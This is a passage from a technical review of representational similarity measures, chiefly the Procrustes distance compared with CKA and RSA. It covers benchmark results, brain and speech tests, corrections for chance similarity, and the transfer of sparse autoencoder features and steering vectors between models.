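CKA is ahead in ten of these 18 comparisons and Procrustes in six. Over the whole benchmark, no measure is best in every domain. Procrustes consistently ranks in the top half of the 24 measures. CKA ranks first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranks first for images. It measures how much an input's ten nearest neighbours in one network overlap with its ten nearest neighbours in the other. Measures based on neighbours also do well on graphs.

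The Procrustes scores in the table are for matrices scaled to unit norm, and the angular shape distance has the same scores. Without the scaling, the score for detecting random labels on BERT rises from 0.49 to 0.86, but the correlation with output differences on GraphSAGE falls from 0.63 to −0.18. This may be because the overall size of the activations differs in networks that have memorised random labels, but also varies between ordinary training runs for reasons unrelated to their outputs. Allowing only permutations of the neurons raises the random-label score on GraphSAGE from 0.43 to 0.90 but lowers the layer-order score on ResNet18 from 0.55 to 0.20.

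Two further studies test how well measures separate families of networks. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 image models from six families, defined by architecture and by whether training used labels. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2026), by the same group, added more measures. Their main score, d′, is the difference between the average similarity within families and the average similarity across families, divided by a pooled standard deviation.

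| Measure | d′, 2025 study | d′, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| CKA | not tested | 3.91 |
| Soft matching of neurons | 3.59 | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | 2.02 | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | not tested | 1.55 |

RSA computes how dissimilar a network's responses are for each pair of inputs, then correlates these dissimilarities across networks. Measures that fit an alignment separate network families less well as the alignment becomes more flexible, from soft matching through Procrustes to unrestricted linear maps. Wu and colleagues conclude that strict alignments preserve features specific to a family. But CKA is invariant to the same rotations as Procrustes and separates the families better, so flexibility alone cannot explain the differences in separation.

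These results are only indirect evidence about the Procrustes distance. In the 2026 study, Wu and colleagues align the networks with the best orthogonal transformation but score them by the average correlation between matched neurons. This score weights weakly and strongly active neurons equally, whereas the distance gives strongly active ones more weight. The ranking also depends on how separation is measured. When Wu and colleagues measured it by the area under the ROC curve in 2025, soft matching and Procrustes scored almost the same, at 0.899 and 0.898.

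The 2025 paper acknowledges that expecting families to form separate clusters is a human intuition, and that networks from different families may converge. In a possible example from the 2026 study, image networks trained without labels clustered together across architectures when Wu and colleagues combined all seven of their measures. If this convergence is real, detecting it will lower a measure's d′.

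### Brain recordings and vowels

Another approach is to construct data that score highly on one measure and see what they contain. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random numbers and gradually adjusted them to raise their similarity to recordings from monkey brains. As the score rose, they checked which principal components of the recordings the artificial data had captured and whether a classifier could decode the monkeys' task variables from those data.

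Data optimised for CKA could score close to the maximum of 1 while still lacking task information present in the recordings. Data optimised for the angular shape distance captured the weaker components much earlier. Cloos and colleagues attribute this to CKA's heavier weighting of strong components, which they measured by replacing one principal component with noise of equal variance. In the worked example above, replacing one of the nine weak directions of X this way would lower CKA only to 0.996 but produce an angle of 16 degrees. The angle is this large because the arccosine is steep near 1.

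Adjusting artificial data towards chosen combinations of the two scores showed that, for one set of recordings, a high Procrustes similarity guaranteed a high CKA, but a high CKA was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes similarities. A small Procrustes angle is therefore a stricter requirement than a high CKA, at least for those recordings. There is no universal threshold for a good score, because the angle at which the artificial data hold most of the task information depends on the dataset. An angle of about 45 degrees was enough for one set of recordings, while another required about 18 degrees.

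Optimising data towards a given score shows which representations can achieve that score, but training may produce different ones. Cloos and colleagues also caution that their results depend on the optimisation method as well as the measures.

Speech provides a reference that does not depend on the networks being compared. Vowels have a known arrangement when plotted by their two lowest resonant frequencies, which standard signal processing can extract from a recording. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) used RSA, CKA and Procrustes to compare 27 representations with this arrangement in 15 languages. For Procrustes, they first reduced each representation to two dimensions.

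The three measures ranked all 27 representations similarly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the rankings. All three placed pretrained speech and audio models ahead of conventional acoustic features, by a similar margin relative to each measure's range. But the 27 include untrained networks and an image model, which are easy to tell apart from the rest. Among the other 16, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91. For English alone, the correlation between the RSA and Procrustes rankings was only 0.64.

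The choice of vowels had a larger effect on the size of the differences. When Khaous and Wisniewski drew random sets of five English vowels, the gap between a speech model and an acoustic baseline under RSA differed by 0.146 on average from one set to another, while the gap itself averaged only 0.055. With five vowels, the choice of set also affected the ranking more than the choice of measure did. The measure mattered more with 14 vowels, where the rankings from different sets correlated at 0.84. This effect of the vowel set applies to comparisons between categories, where researchers decide how to group inputs before computing any distance.

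### What counts as truly similar

Procrustes has a small advantage over CKA in the BERT benchmark, while CKA does better in the ReSi language tests and in separating model families. PWCCA does best in the tests with deleted components and on HANS but separates families poorly. Much of this disagreement comes from how the tests treat random seeds. In the HANS test, the networks differ only in their fine-tuning seed, so a measure should detect differences between seeds. In the tests with training groups or families, differences between networks of the same kind count as noise. A measure that responds strongly to seeds therefore tends to do well on HANS and badly on the group tests. Ding and colleagues' first test treated all sensitivity to seeds as a fault, but HANS showed that some of it reflects real differences in behaviour.

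The tests also differ in how much their results depend on a representation's weaker directions. The deletion test changes these directions by design, and in the monkey recordings they contain some of the task information. These two tests therefore favour Procrustes over CKA, which depends mostly on the largest singular values. Ordinary training does not remove hundreds of components and leave the others intact, so the deletion test may exaggerate how much CKA misses in comparisons of normally trained networks.

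The appropriate ground truth depends on the purpose of the comparison. Of these tests, HANS comes closest to measuring whether two networks will behave alike on unfamiliar inputs. Procrustes does better than CKA on it, and PWCCA does slightly better still. The group and family tests are more relevant to sorting networks by how they were trained, and the evidence from them favours CKA or RSA.

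## What the distance has shown about trained networks

The Procrustes computation produces both a distance and the rotation Q that achieves it. Surveys of brain regions and trained networks use the distance to measure how much representations differ. Interpretability researchers mostly use Q to transfer findings from one network to another. Q can be useful for this even when the networks remain far apart after alignment, so successful transfer is not evidence of a small distance.

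### Maps of brain regions and image networks

Williams and colleagues surveyed the two collections on which they had tested the triangle inequality. The first consists of recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain, made while the mice watched a two-minute film clip. For each region, they pooled the neurons from all recording sessions and used 100 principal components of their responses to 1,600 frames as the representation. The second contains 2,000 image classifiers from NAS-Bench-101, a public database of about 424,000 network architectures. They took representations from five layers of each classifier.

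Most statistical methods need coordinates for each item, and a table of distances does not provide them. Williams and colleagues therefore used multidimensional scaling, which searches for points y₁, y₂, … in ordinary space such that, for every pair of networks,

‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ ≈ θ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

Here θ is the angular shape distance. The match is approximate because shape space is curved. About 20 dimensions were enough for a good fit. With enough dimensions, 95% of the distances were off by at most about 5% for the brain regions and 10% for the image networks. Two dimensions, the usual choice for a plot, distorted the distances badly.

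The coordinates of the brain regions reflected anatomy. Their main direction of variation separated cortical from subcortical regions, and the layers of the primary visual cortex lay close together. A regression on the coordinates also predicted a region's place in the anatomical hierarchy, although only 31 regions had a hierarchy score. The distances came only from responses to the film, so these results link a region's function to its location in the brain.

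For the image networks, the coordinates predicted accuracy on test images, moderately well even from the first layer. This is surprising because the first layer has the same design in all 2,000 networks. Williams and colleagues conclude that the first layers differ only because of the gradients they receive from later layers during training. The design of the later layers affects both these gradients and the accuracy, so the result does not show that a better first layer makes a network more accurate. Networks that were close together in the middle layer also tended to be close in the other four.

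### Changes with depth, training and unfamiliar images

The distance can also compare the layers of a single network. *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) treats each layer as a point and the whole network as a path from the input images to their correct labels. The shortest route between two points is a geodesic, like a great circle on a globe. The paper splits each layer's step into progress along the geodesic towards the labels and deviation from it.

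They trained image classifiers of several depths and widths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and computed the paths from 1,000 test images. Most of their measurements use the arccosine of CKA, but their two most surprising results also hold for the angular shape distance. First, the paths approach the labels gradually but stray far from the geodesic. Second, consecutive steps meet at angles of about 90 degrees, whereas a straight path would give 180. Training made the turns sharper in wide, shallow networks, although they had expected it to straighten the paths.

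Training also lengthened the steps. Deeper networks took shorter steps, and wider residual networks made more progress with less deviation. Different architectures followed similar paths when trained on CIFAR-10, while networks trained on another image dataset diverged from those paths.

These winding paths do not prove that the networks are inefficient. A layer has too few weights to move its representation in every possible direction, so the network may be unable to follow the geodesic. Lange and colleagues also point out that the distance may not reflect how complex a transformation is, because distance is the same in both directions, while a function can be much simpler than its inverse.

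In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) compared dozens of separately trained vision models layer by layer to find where the models agree. They aligned each pair in three ways: by reordering neurons, by an orthogonal transformation, and by an unrestricted linear map. Like Wu and colleagues, they scored each alignment by the correlation between matched activations rather than by Procrustes distance.

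Representations from networks that differed only in their random seed were most similar in the early layers and grew less similar with depth. Unrestricted linear maps aligned them only slightly better than orthogonal ones, which suggests that stretching accounts for little of the difference between seeds. Reordering the neurons aligned them less well than either kind of map but significantly better than chance, so individual neurons correspond to some extent across networks.

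Kapoor and colleagues also followed networks through their first ten passes over the ImageNet training images. Most of the alignment appeared during the first pass, well before the networks could classify accurately. They attribute this alignment mainly to the shared images and architecture, not to convergence on the final solution to the task.

On 17 altered versions of the images, early layers stayed almost as well aligned as on ordinary images, but later layers diverged. Alignment in the later layers correlated with accuracy on the altered images. A comparison that uses only ordinary test images can therefore miss differences that matter on other images.

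### Similarity expected by chance

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024, holds that as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared model of the world, even when some learn from text and others from images. Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that much of the evidence for this convergence comes from two biases that grow with network size.

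The first is the bias that Pospisil and colleagues measured, which comes from having too few inputs for the number of neurons. It becomes extreme when neurons far outnumber inputs. Suppose two matrices of independent random numbers have many more columns (neurons) than rows (inputs). Any two rows of the same matrix are then almost orthogonal, so both kernel matrices are close to a multiple of the identity. After scaling, the distance between the two matrices is close to zero, even though they are unrelated. With eight neurons per input, the angle between them is only about 15 degrees. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which usually weakens the effect.

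The second bias comes from searching for the best match. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so their highest score tends to be larger even when the networks are unrelated.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both biases by shuffling:

1. Compute the similarity score s in the usual way, including any search for the best pair of layers.
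2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, using the same order for all its layers, and repeat the whole computation. Do this many times; in their synthetic tests they used 200 shuffles.
3. Find the threshold τ that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. For a score with a maximum of 1, report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. The correction reduced the correlation between Procrustes similarity and the language models' ability from 0.89 to 0.39, and the correlation for linear CKA from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether two networks give an input the same nearest neighbours. The researchers conclude that larger models are increasingly similar in which inputs they place close together, but find little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

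Two networks can have a smaller Procrustes distance simply because they are wider, so a raw value is hard to interpret without a shuffled baseline, especially when networks differ in width or depth. This affects the surveys by Williams and colleagues less because they compare representations of equal width and use many more inputs than neurons. The baseline correction tests whether the similarity between vision and language models increases with ability, and 0.39 is still a trend, though a weaker one. The correction does not show that the models have no geometry in common.

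### Rotating features from one training run to another

Sparse autoencoders are one of the main tools of interpretability. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder that rewrites a network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, and a decoder that rebuilds the activations from those features. Training one and labelling its features takes a lot of resources, so researchers would like to reuse a trained autoencoder on other networks.

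McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared networks that differ only in their training seed. One group consists of tiny two-layer transformers that check sequences of brackets and have 64 dimensions in their main activations. The other consists of nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512 dimensions. McCann trained an autoencoder on one network, applied it to another, and measured the share of variance in the second network's activations that it could reconstruct. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean.

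Without alignment, the scores were negative at every internal site of the bracket networks and in the later layers of Pythia. After one Procrustes rotation, they rose to between 0.976 and 0.990 for the bracket networks and between 0.85 and 0.99 for Pythia. The rotations looked random. For any rotation R in n dimensions, ‖R − I‖² = 2n − 2 tr R, and the trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so the expected distance from the identity in 512 dimensions is about √(2 × 512) = 32.00. The average for Pythia was 31.99. The rotations' eigenvalues also matched those of random rotations.

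A control weakens the reconstruction result. In the bracket networks, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98, so the autoencoder can rebuild almost anything with roughly the right covariance, whether or not the features represent the same thing in both networks.

A stricter test is whether each feature is active on the same inputs in both networks. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two networks rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation. In the bracket networks, it was between 0.27 and 0.74 after rotation, compared with at least 0.96 for the same feature within one network. Rotation recovers part of the correspondence between features, but much less than the reconstruction scores suggest.

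Another result does not fit the explanation well. Before any rotation, the decoder directions of autoencoders trained separately for different Pythia copies matched closely, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. McCann argues that the decoders match while the encoders read from rotated axes. But a decoder must write in its own network's coordinates, so a random rotation should rotate its directions too. Among about 4,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match would typically have a cosine of only about 0.2. The paper does not explain this discrepancy.

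The paper's abstract also states that the rotation transfers steering vectors, which are directions researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. But the experiments tested only unrotated vectors. In Pythia, these vectors disturbed the other copies' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as they disturbed the original network's outputs. The vectors therefore need some correction, but the experiments don't show that rotation provides it.

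### Labelled features and steering vectors in new models

Two other studies test transfer between different kinds of model. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) start from a sparse autoencoder for Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. About 16,000 features in the autoencoder already have written labels. They align it with GPT-2 and with models from the Qwen, Ministral and Llama families, using 500,000 passages of text, and test the alignment on another 500,000. Because different models split text into different units, they record only the strongest activation of each neuron or feature in each passage.

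One way to find a concept such as chess in a new model is to select the matching features in a labelled autoencoder and map them to the new model. When the mapped concepts were used to rank passages, Procrustes reached an average precision of 0.36 to 0.49. None of the four other methods tested, including linear regression, exceeded 0.24, and a random ranking would score 0.046.

A second test was to find each of 454 neurons in a Llama model from texts about that neuron's topic. The score is the average of 1 divided by the correct neuron's rank, so 1 means the correct neuron always ranks first. Procrustes scored 0.97, the next best method 0.80, linear regression 0.03 and random guessing 0.015.

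To test steering, Puri and colleagues had a language model judge whether the generated text expressed one of ten concepts. They report the increase over unsteered text, at the best steering strength, as a percentage of the largest possible increase. Procrustes scored 24% for GPT-2, 25% for a Qwen model and 85% for Llama when they steered several layers together. On the Llama test, the next best method scored 48% and random directions scored 2%. Two simpler methods slightly outperformed Procrustes at one Llama layer.

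In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) align directions that affect a model's output, rather than the model's activations on shared inputs. For each word, they find the direction at a chosen layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, now or later in the text. This direction is v = Jᵀu, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the final layer with respect to the chosen layer, averaged over many texts, and u holds the word's output weights. The matrices they align therefore have one row per word.

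Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations between language models on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others that shared no word stem with the first set. The tests covered 56 directed pairings of models from different families. Steering a model towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy", and by more than that of "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow compared these side effects for the mapped steering vector and the receiving model's own vector across 2,499 other words. At middle depth, the rank correlation was 0.78 for the rotation and 0.85 for ridge regression, their best unconstrained linear map. In late layers, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.78. Rotations fitted to shuffled word pairs gave no positive correlation.

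The headline result that a rotation recovers 92% of the best linear map's effect comes from these figures. The 92% is a ratio of two correlations, not of two effect sizes. Most of the missing 8% comes from stretching. When Murphy and Brostow also rescaled the axes using each model's own covariance, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.77, nearly equal to those of ridge regression.

They then carried vectors from language models into models that process or generate images:

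| Receiving model | Measure | Rotation | Ridge regression | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about images | New object reported | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| SDXL, an image generator | New object drawn | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| 19 ImageNet classifiers | Rise in the class's log odds | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |

One test on Qwen3-VL added the vector for "elephant" minus the vector for "dog" to one half of an image containing two dogs. In tests of this kind, the model reported the new object in that half alone 92% of the time, compared with 0.05% without steering and 0% with a shuffled rotation. The model still reported the new object 26% of the time on a plain grey image, so the vector's effect did not depend entirely on what the image contained.

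The ImageNet classifiers are the strictest test of a link between language and vision because their training included no text. Transfer works, but its effect is only 23% as large as that of the classifier's own vector. About two-thirds of the increase also went to related classes, so a general category makes up much of what the rotation transfers.

Linear regression fails badly in Puri and colleagues' retrieval test but usually beats the rotation in Murphy and Brostow's. Puri and colleagues found that regression got worse as they added training text beyond a certain point, so its failure may be due more to how they fitted it than to the models. An orthogonal map is more constrained, so its fit is less likely to go wrong, which makes it a good practical choice even when the true relationship includes some stretching.

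Neither study establishes that the models are close in Procrustes distance. Puri and colleagues do not report distances. Murphy and Brostow measure similarity mainly with CKA, which averages 0.78 in late layers. They also report a Procrustes similarity of 0.77 there, against 0.40 for shuffled words. If that similarity is the cosine of the angular shape distance, the models are about 40 degrees apart after the best rotation. A steering vector only has to point in roughly the right direction, so it can work despite a gap of this size.

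### Matching geometry and matching computation

Two networks may compute their answers differently even when the distance between them is small. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained 20 networks normally and 20 with an extra objective that pushed neurons to specialise in particular digits. Both groups classified about 98.5% of digits correctly.

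The Procrustes score was 0.950 for the ordinary networks and 0.941 for the specialised ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. CKA was 0.976 for both. A measure of how the neurons' response patterns are arranged relative to one another was 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.502 for the specialised ones. The specialised networks also relied on more separate sets of neurons for different digits and were less accurate on heavily blurred images (28% against 32%).

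McCann's bracket networks also support the objection. Their activations match well after rotation and their outputs are nearly the same, yet the components that matter most differ between seeds. After McCann aligned the weights as closely as possible, the effects of removing each of ten components in one network correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with the effects in the others.

Defenders of the Procrustes distance can reply that it ignores the arrangement of individual neurons by design, and that stricter distances exist for detecting specialised neurons. Bertram and colleagues accept that similarity measures of this kind were never meant to show that two networks use the same circuits. A small distance does support the conclusion that linear readouts of the two representations will be similar on average, under the conditions of a proof by Harvey and colleagues.

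The digit experiment does not isolate the effect of how neurons are arranged, because the extra objective changed how sharply they respond as well as how they cluster. The difference on blurred images was small and not significant at any single level of blur. In a separate series of networks compared with an ordinary one, stronger specialisation lowered the Procrustes score from 0.981 to 0.925. Since later layers diverge more on altered images, measuring the distance on blurred digits might have separated the two groups.

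These replies support the distance as a measure of what a network represents, but not as evidence that two networks share a mechanism. Showing a shared mechanism requires intervening in both networks and comparing the effects. Murphy and Brostow's steering tests do this for individual words, but the agreement is partial. Their rotated vectors show that similar directions push two models towards similar outputs, which could happen even if the layers in between compute differently.
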